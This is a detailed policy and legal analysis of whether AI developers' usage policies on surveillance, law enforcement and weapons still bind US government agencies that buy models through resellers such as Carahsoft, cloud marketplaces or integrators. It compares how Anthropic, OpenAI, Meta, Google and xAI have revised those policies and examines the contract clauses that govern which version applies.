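# Whether an AI developer's usage policy still binds when its model is resold to government

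## How government agencies buy AI models, and who signs what

A usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, is an AI developer's published list of things customers may not do with its models. Most large developers restrict surveillance, but their wording varies considerably. In September 2025 Anthropic barred customers from tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. OpenAI barred only the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow any legal monitoring, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*.

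US government agencies have become large customers for AI models, and they often buy them from a reseller, cloud provider or defence contractor rather than from the developer. These sellers have their own contracts, and whether the developer's usage policy binds the official using the model depends on those contracts. For example, a developer's policy may forbid watchlisting, which means nominating people to a government list of suspected threats, compiling records on them, and screening others against the list. An analyst who asks a model to build a file on someone from travel records and social media posts may be doing something the policy forbids, but the developer may have no agreement with the analyst's agency.

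### Who a usage policy binds

A developer's usage policy binds a customer only when the customer agrees to it, usually by accepting terms of service in return for access. Under the principle of privity of contract, only the parties to a contract owe the duties in it, and as a rule only they can sue on it. Someone who buys a kettle from a shop, for example, has a contract with the shop but not with the manufacturer. Similarly, when a model is resold to a government agency, the developer can bind the reseller, but the agency owes nothing under the policy unless the agency's own contract incorporates the policy.

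Even putting a developer's terms into the reseller's government contract may not be enough to protect the developer, as a small software company, Avue Technologies, discovered. Avue sold a human-resources platform to agencies through Carahsoft, a reseller that now also carries Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. *Federal Circuit Opens the Door for Software Companies Selling Through Resellers* (National Law Review, 2024) describes the background to the sale, and *Avue v. HHS* (Whitcomb Law) describes the outcome. The government put Avue's licence terms into Carahsoft's contract in 2012, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered the platform in 2015. Avue later claimed over $41 million, alleging that FDA staff had downloaded more than 5,700 proprietary documents and kept using them after the subscription ended. The FDA replied that it had no contract with Avue.

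The dispute went to the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between agencies and their contractors, then to a federal appeals court and back to the board. In July 2024 the board assumed for the sake of argument that the licence bound the FDA, but still ruled against Avue. The FDA had paid Carahsoft, and neither the order nor the standing contract named Avue as a party. Avue therefore had no procurement contract to sue on under the Contract Disputes Act, which governs such claims.

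The ruling is narrow. The board accepted that a software licence can become enforceable against an end user; Avue's problem was that it brought its claim under a statute for procurement contracts and did not hold one. The ruling is still awkward for an AI developer, because its restriction might be in the agency's contract while the company best placed to complain under that contract is a reseller, which has little reason to start a dispute with its own customer.

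A developer that has no contract with the government can sometimes sue it for copyright infringement instead. In 2013 the Navy installed graphics software from a German company, Bitmanagement, on every computer in its intranet. Bitmanagement had licensed the software through a reseller, so it had no express agreement with the government, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. It sued for infringement. A trial court found that the Navy had an implied licence, but the appeals court vacated that decision, according to Justia's summary, *Bitmanagement Software GMBH v. United States* (2021). Copyright law mainly covers copying, though, and an agency that sends questions to a model on someone else's servers copies no software. A developer that objects to what the agency asked the model to do will probably have to rely on a contract.

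### The reseller's schedule contract

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined agencies' AI purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, and Congress recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI across the government.

Government agencies get much of their access to the best-known models through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved vendors. It settles prices and terms with each vendor in a standing contract, and any eligible agency can then place an order. On 5 August 2025 GSA announced that it was adding Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the catalogue. Agencies would otherwise have spent months negotiating their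 own terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025).

The vendor holding the schedule contract is often a reseller. Carahsoft, for example, holds one that runs from 2018 to 2028. Its *xAI Government Procurement Contracts* lists Grok under that contract and under separate NASA and Army purchasing contracts. GSA signs the schedule contract with Carahsoft, and the agency then signs an order with Carahsoft and pays it. Carahsoft has a separate agreement with the developer. Agency staff log in to the developer's own product through the agency's accounts, and the developer ordinarily runs the service. The developer can therefore handle every request without being a party to the government's contract with the reseller.

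Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they bought AI for disaster planning under an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. The existing contract limited the AI terms they could include, and they could not make the vendor test the product after the award. An agency that orders from a catalogue largely accepts the terms already there, whether they favour the developer, the reseller or the government.

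### OneGov and the one-dollar deals

In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, a strategy of negotiating a single price and baseline terms with each technology supplier on behalf of the whole government. Each agency still places its own order, obtains quotes and documents its choice under the normal rules, because a OneGov agreement is not itself a purchase, according to GSA's *OneGov IT*. GSA wants developers to eventually become the prime contractors, which would put them in direct contract with the government and remove much of the privity problem. But it ran many of the early offers through resellers, which it describes as an intentional transition.

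The AI offers of 2025 were nearly free. GSA announced OpenAI's offer on 6 August (GSA, 2025) and Anthropic's, which was open to all three branches of government, on 12 August (GSA, 2025). Google made an offer the same month, xAI in September, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, later in the year. The table compares those prices with the ones on *Buy SI*, a GSA page for government buyers that was updated on 25 November 2026. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term GSA now uses for AI.) Developers measure use in tokens, which are small pieces of text.

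| Supplier | Offer in 2025 | Price in late November 2026 | Ordering path GSA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 for a year | 50% off tokens until December 2028 | Reseller |
| Anthropic | $1 for up to a year | 40% off tokens until January 2029 | Reseller |
| Google | $0.47 per agency for a year | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 | Reseller |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 | Reseller |
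| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency for 18 months | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 | Direct, on GSA's online store |

According to GSA, Perplexity signed the first direct OneGov contract for AI. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reports another direct contract, signed in October 2026 with (US)AI, a small Maryland firm. Nineteen months after launching the OneGov strategy, GSA was still sending buyers to a reseller for models from the four developers agencies are most likely to want.

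The original Claude offer shows that even a cheap purchase can have several layers. GSA negotiated it, but buyers could get it only through Carahsoft's schedule contract, according to Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*. Carahsoft limited it to civilian agencies, the courts and Congress, which left out the Pentagon. It also advertised that Claude for Government could handle law enforcement data, because the product had passed FedRAMP High, a demanding federal security review for cloud services. That review covers how safely a service stores data and doesn't determine what an agency may do with the data, but a buyer could easily confuse the two.

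In the autumn of 2026, usage-based prices replaced the one-dollar offers. GSA announced OpenAI's new terms in September, and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported Anthropic's in October. GSA had removed Anthropic from OneGov earlier in the year, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and later let it return. Google has kept its flat price through two extensions. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported the second in November. GSA credits the AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and widening access for some 3.5 million federal employees.

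Two features of the newer deals matter more for a usage policy than the discount. OpenAI's deal incorporates GSA's own AI terms, so government terms now apply alongside the developer's. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's deals are also open to state, local and tribal governments, so a city police department can order on the same basis as a federal agency.

### Cloud marketplaces and integrators

OpenAI's 2026 agreement also lets agencies order through cloud marketplaces. These are catalogues run by companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, where customers with a cloud account can switch on other companies' software. The agency's contract is then with the cloud provider or a reseller of its services. The agency holds the cloud account, and the provider often runs the model on its own servers. GSA's deals also encourage this route, with up to $1 billion in credits for Amazon's cloud and a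 free first year of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant (*OneGov Agreements*, 2026).

An agency may also buy through an integrator, a contractor such as Palantir that builds a model into its own product and sells that product to the agency. The agency signs with the integrator, which has its own agreement with the developer or a cloud provider. The integrator usually holds the account with the model's supplier, and officials log in to a case-management or analysis tool that may not carry the developer's name. The model can run on the developer's servers, a commercial cloud or a closed government network. An agency can also put a contractor in this position by authorising it in writing, under GSA's rules, to order from a OneGov agreement on the agency's behalf.

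Watchlisting is likelier to happen here than in a general chatbot, because the integrator's software is where the records are.

GAO distinguishes agency-directed AI purchases from vendor-driven ones. In an agency-directed purchase, officials define a need, plan the acquisition and write AI terms to suit it. The Department of Homeland Security did this when it used the schedule to buy generative AI for drafting disaster-mitigation plans. In a vendor-driven purchase, the supplier offers AI that the agency did not ask for. GSA, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a customer-service chatbot with it. GSA officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra and that they had never set a requirement for one.

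The agency-directed approach is slower, and GAO sees advantages in letting vendors upgrade their products quickly. But it worries that in vendor-driven acquisitions, missing AI terms expose agencies to unplanned costs and to models that grow less reliable over time. Agencies could overlook a use restriction in the same way. If nobody negotiated over the chatbot, probably nobody asked whose model it ran on or what that developer forbids. How often this happens is unknown. GAO studied 13 acquisitions in depth, covering 44 contracts and agreements, and cautions that the sample does not represent federal buying as a whole. GSA does tell buyers in its purchasing guidance that they may already have AI through their existing tools or cloud platforms.

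### The directly negotiated defence agreement

The Pentagon can buy AI models without a reseller. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These were other transaction agreements, which Congress allows for research and prototypes and which generally fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases. The developer and the Pentagon sign directly with each other and agree on where the model runs. The Pentagon's users hold the accounts.

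Privity is simplest in these agreements because the developer is a party and can enforce any terms it negotiated into the text. But the Pentagon can also negotiate the usage policy out, and both sides have fewer standard clauses to fall back on. Outsiders have a harder time finding out what the two agreed. GAO credits these agreements with flexibility that attracts companies new to government work, but has also found that they risk less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts.

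### Three tests for a restriction

Whichever way an agency buys, three questions decide whether a restriction still has force by the time an official uses the model.

To be part of the contract, a usage restriction must appear in the agreement the agency signed or in a document that agreement incorporates, and no higher-ranking document may override it. A policy on the developer's website does not meet these conditions by itself.

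A breach by an official can be detected only if someone with a reason to care about the restriction can find out what the official did. A developer has some chance of finding out if it runs the service for an agency's own accounts, but may have none if its model runs inside an integrator's product on a government network.

A developer might enforce its usage policy by suing, suspending the account or refusing to renew, but whether it can do each of these depends on its place in the resale chain. Avue could not win its claim before the contract board, but it controlled its own platform and at one point suspended the FDA's access. It restored the service when the FDA asked.

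## What the usage policies forbid, and how developers changed them for governments

Even when an agency's contract incorporates a usage policy, the policy restrains an official only if its wording covers what the official is doing. Developers word their policies differently and revise them. Between January 2024 and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each rewrote published rules or made exceptions to them in ways that affected government customers.

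### What each developer forbids

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on surveillance. It announced the current version in its *2026 Usage Policy update* on 8 October 2026, and the rules took effect on 12 November. The *Usage Policy* bars customers from tracking people without consent through their location, biometrics (physical identifiers such as faces and fingerprints), movements, online activities, communications or associations. The ban covers both live tracking and "analysis of previously collected data". Its examples include facial recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in law enforcement investigations. Customers also may not build or improve tools for this kind of surveillance, or use biometric data to sort people by race, politics or religion.

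The same section bars customers from using Claude to "make or suggest decisions" about whom to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute or release early. Police and courts may still use it for legal research and analysis.

OpenAI relies more on its own approval. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid anyone to use its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". Under a separate list, customers may "never" build facial recognition databases without the subjects' consent, remotely identify people in public places by their biometrics in real time, or classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits.

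Google, Meta and xAI have published much shorter rules. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but has no rule specifically for police. Meta's policy for Llama 4, a model that anyone can download, forbids collecting or inferring sensitive information about people unless the user has a legal right to do so. It also forbids military use and espionage. xAI's policy of January 2025 mostly requires customers to obey the law, respect privacy and not harm people.

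| Developer | Version | Tracking and profiling | Law enforcement | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November 2026 | No tracking without the person's consent, live or from stored data | No making or suggesting decisions to investigate, arrest or charge | No weapons development, and no software for targeting or fire control |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | No monitoring or profiling from private information without the person's authorisation | Only with OpenAI's approval | No development, procurement or use |
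| Google | December 2024 | No tracking or monitoring without consent | No specific rule | No specific rule, but a ban on help with illegal goods |
| Meta (Llama 4) | April 2025 | No collecting sensitive information without a legal right | No specific rule | No weapons development or military use, with a waiver for US national security |
| xAI | January 2025 | No violating a person's privacy | No specific rule | No weapons of mass destruction |

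Anthropic's and Google's rules allow surveillance only with the consent of the person being watched, which a suspect will rarely give. But Meta's rule allows surveillance that the law permits, so an agency with legal authority already complies.

### How single words decide the outcome

The ban on "unauthorized monitoring" that Gizmodo found in OpenAI's policy in September 2025 didn't specify who had to authorise the monitoring. If a judge or a statute could, the ban didn't stop a police force with a warrant. It also might not have stopped an agency whose lawyers thought it needed no warrant.

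OpenAI rewrote the policy the following month. The late-2025 and current versions of its *Usage policies* both forbid customers from monitoring or profiling individuals' private information "without their authorization". "Their" most naturally refers to the individuals, so a warrant would no longer be enough.

But OpenAI's current policy also incorporates its Principles for National Security Partnerships, a separate document for government customers. OpenAI refuses there to support mass domestic surveillance, which it defines as including "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". The word "their" is missing again. A programme that Congress has authorised, and that operates under some constraints, would probably fall outside this part of the definition however many people it covered. Other parts might still apply, such as the ban on inferring sensitive traits about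 identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them.

The word "suggest" in Anthropic's policy matters just as much. Suppose a police department has tips about 200 possible suspects, and a detective asks a model to rank the suspects by who most deserves investigation, then reads the ranking and picks ten. Under Anthropic's policy the ranking is itself a violation, because the model has suggested whom to investigate. OpenAI forbids the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and here the detective reviewed the ranking. If OpenAI had approved the department's use, the ranking could well be acceptable, provided it didn't rest on the suspects' personal traits.

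Two of OpenAI's "never" rules also have narrow wording. Customers may not predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" personal traits or profiling, so a prediction that also considered a reported threat would seem to fall outside the rule. The rule on biometric identification in public covers only "real-time" use, so it doesn't cover running facial recognition on last week's camera footage, though the general privacy rule might.

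Anthropic's policy also has gaps. It forbids compiling dossiers on people, but only "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". An agency could argue that its purpose is vetting or public safety. Another rule forbids building profiles from several sources of personal data, but only if the profiles both further another forbidden use and are for sale, licensing or disclosure to third parties. That rule does not cover an agency that keeps the profiles to itself, although the tracking ban may still apply.

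Anthropic has also relaxed its rule against scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) banned the practice outright, but the current text bans it only "without notification or their consent". An agency could argue that a published notice is enough notification.

An immigration agency might use a single file for both a task that Anthropic permits and one that it forbids. Anthropic allows customers to use Claude to help determine someone's immigration or asylum status, provided a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the applicant learns that AI was involved. It forbids using Claude to recommend that officers detain the same applicant as part of a law enforcement process, even if someone reviews the recommendation.

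### OpenAI, Meta and Google open the door to defence work

Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. The revision of 10 January removed the phrase "military and warfare" but kept a ban on using the service to develop or use weapons. A military cyber-defence or logistics unit could then use the service under the same rules as any other customer, including the weapons ban. OpenAI later said that some national security work fitted its mission, citing cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

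The changelog that OpenAI publishes with its policy describes that date's update as one "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance" and does not mention the military. The remaining weapons ban is also less firm than it looks. The current policy forbids weapons "development, procurement, or use", but OpenAI states in its national security principles that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed". It says these uses need closer scrutiny and that humans must keep appropriate judgment over the use of force. Someone who read only the public policy would reasonably conclude that OpenAI forbids any use of its models in targeting.

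Meta instead left the ban on military use and espionage in its published policy and treated the government's use as an exception. On 4 November 2024 it announced that Llama could be used by US agencies working on defence and national security and by their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The Llama 4 policy, released five months later, still contained the ban. A contractor that reads only the policy will therefore not learn that Meta has already waived the ban for much of the contractor's work.

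On 4 February 2025 Google changed its AI principles, rather than a usage policy. It had published the principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. They listed applications Google would not pursue, among them weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In 2025 Google replaced the list with a commitment to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

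The 2018 list was a pledge about Google's own conduct that customers had never agreed to, so removing it didn't lift any restriction from their contracts. The removal affected which deals Google would be willing to sign, because employees and journalists could no longer hold the company to a public commitment when it negotiated its next defence contract.

### Anthropic's law-enforcement language

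Anthropic's early *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbade "any law enforcement application", with two exceptions for US law enforcement organisations. They could use Claude for back-office work such as accounting and call-centre support. They could also use it to analyse data on missing persons "and other applications", as long as these did not impair anyone's liberty or human rights. The second exception could have allowed most of the law enforcement uses that the policy otherwise forbade.

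In June 2024 Anthropic narrowed that exception by adding a word, so that it covered missing persons and "other related applications". The same revision dropped a sentence from the 2023 policy that forbade businesses to collect information about people to "track, target or report on their identity", which comes close to describing how an agency compiles a watchlist. The new policy instead barred tracking a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication" without consent.

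Anthropic rewrote the section again in its *Usage policy update* (2025), published on 15 August and effective a month later. The company explained that its exceptions had made it hard to tell which police uses it permitted. It removed the exceptions and the general ban they qualified. The new section only listed "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes". Anthropic stated that the update "does not change what is allowed or prohibited".

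That may accurately describe how Anthropic enforced the policy, but the two texts work differently. The 2024 text forbade police uses it didn't mention. The newer one allows them unless they fall under a general standard, such as the current ban on applications that impair civil liberties. The newer text would be much better for an agency in a dispute, because Anthropic would have to show that a prohibition covers the use.

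The FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement found the rewritten policy an obstacle, according to Semafor reporting that Gizmodo summarised that September. One administration official complained that Anthropic was making a moral judgment about how law enforcement does its work.

### The revisions of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their published rules on law enforcement.

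Anthropic described most of its changes as clarifications and wrote that they drew on misuse it had observed over the past year in surveillance, weapons development and influence operations. Some of the new wording seems to go further than clarifying. The ban on making "determinations on criminal justice applications" now covers making or suggesting decisions, expressly including the decision to investigate. The tracking ban now also covers online activities and associations, and the added phrase about previously collected data means an agency can no longer argue that it is only searching records it already has.

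A change that only clarifies an existing rule still has some effect. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that once a rule is explicit, a customer or a company's own lawyers can hold a product team to it. A reseller or integrator that has promised to follow the policy can also be held to it.

Anthropic also widened its weapons rules. In April, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) recorded a version that banned designing "weaponization and delivery processes", as well as systems meant to harm people. The November text adds software and components for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and forbids arming drones. The company had found several attempts to use Claude for weapons guidance or control software, according to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), which drew on a report in The Verge. This matters for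 defence contractors because code is the part of a weapon that a language model can most easily help with.

OpenAI's late-2025 policy required its approval for "national security or intelligence purposes". A revision dated 21 October added law enforcement purposes to that rule. Before the revision, a police department could use the service without asking OpenAI first, if it followed the other rules.

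It is unclear how this approval requirement fits with OpenAI's OneGov agreement, under which a city police department can order ChatGPT through a reseller. The policy does not treat a purchase as approval. OpenAI says that its exceptions may require written terms, and that they cover only "the approved partner, use, and conditions". A department that wants to use ChatGPT in investigations would be wise to get written approval from OpenAI itself, because a reseller's salesperson may be unable to grant it.

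### The government exception clause

Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on 6 June 2024 allows the company to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the policy's restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". The contract's restrictions and the available safeguards must be adequate, "in Anthropic's judgment", to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. The 2023 policy had no special provision for government customers, and the current policy repeats the 2024 clause word for word.

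The clause requires a contract, so an agency can't exempt itself by citing its own legal powers. The contract is also supposed to replace the use restrictions it relaxes with others. But Anthropic alone decides whether the safeguards are adequate, and in principle it could use the clause to relax any rule in the policy, including those on surveillance and weapons.

The same month, Anthropic described its first exceptions, which would let carefully selected agencies use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity so that diplomats had time to act. Every other restriction would remain, including those on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. Anthropic's help page on the exceptions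 also lists domestic surveillance as still forbidden. At first the exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier in the company's system for classifying how dangerous a model might be.

The clause lets Anthropic permit more than these limits allow. The limits describe what Anthropic had chosen to allow in 2024, and it can choose differently in a later contract without changing the public policy.

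OpenAI added a similar provision in 2026 that lets it grant "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions" after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. All national security and law enforcement customers must still comply with OpenAI's rules on human judgment and its ban on mass domestic surveillance. Google's policy of December 2024 also allows exceptions where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm.

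The argument for such clauses is that public bodies have lawful duties that private users don't. A rule requiring consent sensibly stops a jealous husband from tracking his wife's phone, but it would also stop a detective whose court order permits tracking without consent. An intelligence agency watching a foreign army for signs of an invasion can't ask for consent either. Without an exception clause, a developer would have to refuse all such work or weaken the rule for private users too.

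OpenAI also argues that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. It says that protecting people sometimes involves force or intrusions on privacy, and that "those decisions belong to" governments as long as they answer to their public and act within the rule of law.

The main objection is that exceptions can be kept secret. ConductAtlas' *Governmental Customer AUP Carve-Out*, an entry from a commercial service that tracks changes in company policies, points out that Anthropic's clause has no mechanism for disclosing which exceptions the company has granted. The published bans on surveillance and weapons may not apply to a particular agency, and people outside the deal can't find out whether they do. This also weakens OpenAI's argument, because the public can hold its government to account for a decision about surveillance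 only if it knows about the decision.

Developers have disclosed some information voluntarily, each choosing what to release. Anthropic described its foreign intelligence exceptions in general terms, and OpenAI published some of the language in its Pentagon contract, including a term that allows use for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI also expects its decisions under the national security principles to build up into "case law", which it plans to share "with the company". Outsiders can read a court's case law and object when a judge departs from it, but they could do little of that with precedents that stay inside OpenAI.

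Some secrecy is reasonable, since an intelligence agency can't publish what it is looking for. But that hardly justifies hiding that an exception exists or which public rules it relaxes. Anthropic's 2024 announcement disclosed roughly that much without apparent harm, so the case for exceptions seems much stronger than the case for keeping them secret.

### Buyers further down the chain

By its own terms, Anthropic's policy applies to customers who get Claude through "cloud providers and authorized resellers", and to the end users of products that contain Claude. Cornelißen concludes that the policy binds a company using Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud just as it binds a direct customer. That is right for a company that accepted the policy when it signed up, but not for an agency that never accepted it.

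OpenAI's 2026 revision requires anyone who runs a platform that gives third parties direct access to its models to get OpenAI's approval first. The requirement doesn't apply to a company merely because it builds a model into its own application. A marketplace that passes requests straight to the model therefore probably needs approval, but an integrator that sells a case-management tool probably doesn't, so OpenAI is less likely to know about the integrator's customers.

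Resale creates a similar problem for the exception clause. The clause describes contracts between Anthropic and a governmental customer, but an agency that buys through a reseller may have no contract with Anthropic. Only the ordinary policy would be available to that agency unless it had a separate agreement or the reseller's contract included the exception on Anthropic's behalf.

Revisions can also fail to reach the buyer. The information company Thomson Reuters publishes terms for the outside software in its products, and one exhibit is a copy of Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), marked version 1.4. That copy has the original ban on any law enforcement application. It lacks the government exception clause and the 2026 language on stored data and on suggesting whom to investigate. If a customer's contract relies on that exhibit and has no term that brings in later versions, the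 customer has agreed to rules that Anthropic replaced in 2024.

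## How a usage policy is written into a reseller's government contract

A reseller that offers an AI model on a GSA schedule contract usually attaches the developer's terms of service, edited to fit federal law. Carahsoft has attached Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* to its contract, with a copy of the usage policy at the back. The terms are undated, but Carahsoft had posted them by July 2025, and their newest attachments took effect in May 2025. Later terms may have replaced them. GSA announced in February 2026 that it was dropping Anthropic from the schedule, but reversed this after a court issued an injunction in March. GSA and Anthropic made a new agreement in October. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes the agreement but does not mention usage terms.

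The agency places its order with Carahsoft, but the terms are drafted as an agreement between Anthropic and the "Ordering Activity", meaning the agency, with signature lines for both. OpenAI took the same approach in its schedule terms, which GSA approved on 30 April 2026. An agency that buys through a reseller may therefore have promised the developer directly that it will follow the usage policy. Such a promise doesn't guarantee the developer a remedy. Avue lost before the contract board even though its licence was also in Carahsoft's contract.

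### What federal law changes in a developer's terms

Agencies normally buy commercial software under the licence the vendor offers everyone else, but only as far as that licence is consistent with federal law. Schedule contracts therefore usually incorporate the licence along with a standard clause on terms that conflict with federal law, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

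One common conflict is with the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. Commercial terms often require the customer to indemnify the vendor, that is, to pay the vendor's costs if the customer's conduct gets the vendor sued. Because the size of those costs can't be known in advance, an official who agreed would be promising an unlimited sum. The government treats such promises as unenforceable.

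Under GSA's standard clause for commercial contracts, federal law governs the licence, and disputes fall under the Contract Disputes Act instead of going to arbitration or a state court. A vendor that thinks an agency has broken the licence must keep providing the service while it pursues its claim. The licence binds the agency but not its individual staff, so an analyst who breaks the usage policy is not personally liable to the developer.

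GSA's clause also lets the vendor change its terms unilaterally only if the change is not material. A change is material if it significantly alters the government's rights or obligations, raises prices, lowers the level of service, or limits a right the government has elsewhere in the contract. Both sides must sign a material change before it takes effect.

When the licence and GSA's clause conflict, GSA's clause wins. In the long-standing order of precedence for commercial purchases, the description of what the government is buying comes first. The paragraphs on disputes and unenforceable licence terms come next, and software licences rank below them. (GSA has also written a separate AI clause that can override a developer's terms.)

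These older rules don't stop a developer from restricting how an agency uses its model. A ban on watchlisting doesn't require the agency to spend unappropriated money or go to arbitration, so it can stay in the contract. The rules mostly limit what the developer can do if the agency ignores the ban.

OpenAI's schedule terms show how a vendor adapts a commercial contract. An addendum for government customers deletes any requirement to arbitrate, but the main agreement still contains two definitions that no longer have any use, one of a "batch" as up to 50 claimants and one of the initials of an arbitration company.

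### Which version of the policy the agency accepts

Under Anthropic's terms, an agency and its staff "may only use the Services in compliance with" the terms, including the usage policy. The attached policy took effect on 6 June 2024, before Anthropic removed its general ban on law enforcement uses. An FBI office that ordered under these terms could use Claude to summarise documents, because the policy lists that as a back-office use, but not to look for suspects in phone records.

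A buyer could easily miss this, because Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative* advertises Claude for Government as suitable for law enforcement data.

For watchlisting, the attached policy is stricter than the current one on trustworthiness scoring, which it bans even if the people scored have been notified. It is looser on stored travel records because it lacks the 2026 wording on previously collected data.

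The attached version may not always apply. Another paragraph of the terms incorporates the usage policy in effect when the agency's first order starts. If that order began in December 2026, Anthropic could argue that the November 2026 policy applies, while the agency could argue for the 2024 policy in its contract file. The agency would have a reasonable case, since the attached text is the one the government had a chance to review.

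OpenAI's terms are clearer about which version of its usage policies applies, but they include only a link to the policies. The applicable version is the one in effect at the latest of three dates: the start of the agreement, the agency's most recent order, or the renewal of the service. An order placed in December 2026 would therefore be subject to OpenAI's requirement that customers get approval before using its models for national security or intelligence purposes. An agency would be wise to save a copy of the policies on the day it orders, because OpenAI can change the linked page.

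OpenAI's terms have a more serious weakness, however, because they rank the order form first among the contract documents and OpenAI's policies last. When an agency buys through a reseller, the agency and the reseller sign the order form, but OpenAI does not.

If a border agency's order describes the purchase as "ChatGPT for screening travellers against security watchlists", the agency could argue that this description overrides any conflicting rule in the usage policies. OpenAI could reply that describing a task does not waive the need for OpenAI's approval, so the two documents don't conflict. That reply would be much weaker if the order expressly allowed screening without that approval. OpenAI might then have a complaint against the reseller for signing the order, depending on their private agreement, but the agency would have a good argument that its contract permitted the use.

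### When the developer changes the policy

Anthropic can update its usage policy by emailing the agency, but the update does not apply during the current order unless the agency buys additional services. An agency that began a one-year order in September 2026 would not have to follow a rule on stored data added that November until September 2027. If it bought 50 more seats in January, the new policy would apply from that purchase.

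The same delay applies when Anthropic relaxes a rule. When Anthropic removed its general ban on law enforcement uses from the public policy in September 2025, an agency partway through an order was still formally bound by the old ban. Anthropic was unlikely to complain, though, about a use it had just stopped prohibiting.

The exception for additional purchases may matter more under the October 2026 agreement, because agencies now pay for Claude by usage, with no minimum spend. The July 2025 wording suits a fixed number of seats better than metered usage. If it still applies, Anthropic could argue that each month's usage is a purchase of additional services, so that an update binds the agency almost immediately. The agency would answer that it is drawing on an order it has already placed.

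Two paragraphs on material changes also conflict. In one, Anthropic and the agency agree to negotiate if the agency believes a policy update is material under GSA's clause. In the other, the agency agrees in advance that policy updates are "non-material changes".

Anthropic could rely on the second paragraph to refuse to negotiate. But the agency probably has the better argument, because GSA's clause takes precedence over the licence and defines a material change by its effects. If Anthropic banned something the agency was already doing daily, the agency's obligations would change significantly, regardless of the update's label in the licence. This argument would matter most at renewal, when the update would otherwise take effect.

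OpenAI avoids this contradiction. It can make non-material updates by posting them on its website, but a material update takes effect only once both parties sign it. Under both companies' terms, a developer that discovers a new kind of misuse may have to wait months before a new rule binds its existing government customers. Until then, it has to rely on the rules already in the contract to stop that use.

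Anthropic's terms let only one kind of policy change take effect faster. Changes needed to comply with a new law or regulation apply as soon as Anthropic posts them or notifies the agency. If Congress restricted AI watchlisting, for example, Anthropic could add the restriction to its policy during an order.

### Asking questions and cutting off service

Anthropic's terms require an agency to cooperate with "reasonable requests for information" about its compliance with the usage policy, so Anthropic can ask it to verify how it uses Claude. Such requests are particularly useful when an agency runs Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud because, according to the same terms, Anthropic has no technical access to what the agency submits there.

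The duty is limited because the terms set no deadline for an answer and give Anthropic no right to inspect the agency's records. A police or intelligence agency could also say that a request to describe a live investigation is unreasonable.

OpenAI's schedule terms impose no comparable general duty, but an addendum for its FedRAMP service requires agencies that build applications on its models to run moderation software and to notify OpenAI if they detect "notable spikes on high severity abuse". That could catch an employee misusing the system, but an agency that compiled a watchlist as official policy would probably not regard its own programme as abuse.

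On their face, Anthropic's terms let it terminate or suspend an agency's use "immediately", upon notice, if the agency or any user breaks them. Under the attached usage policy, Anthropic may also throttle, suspend or terminate access.

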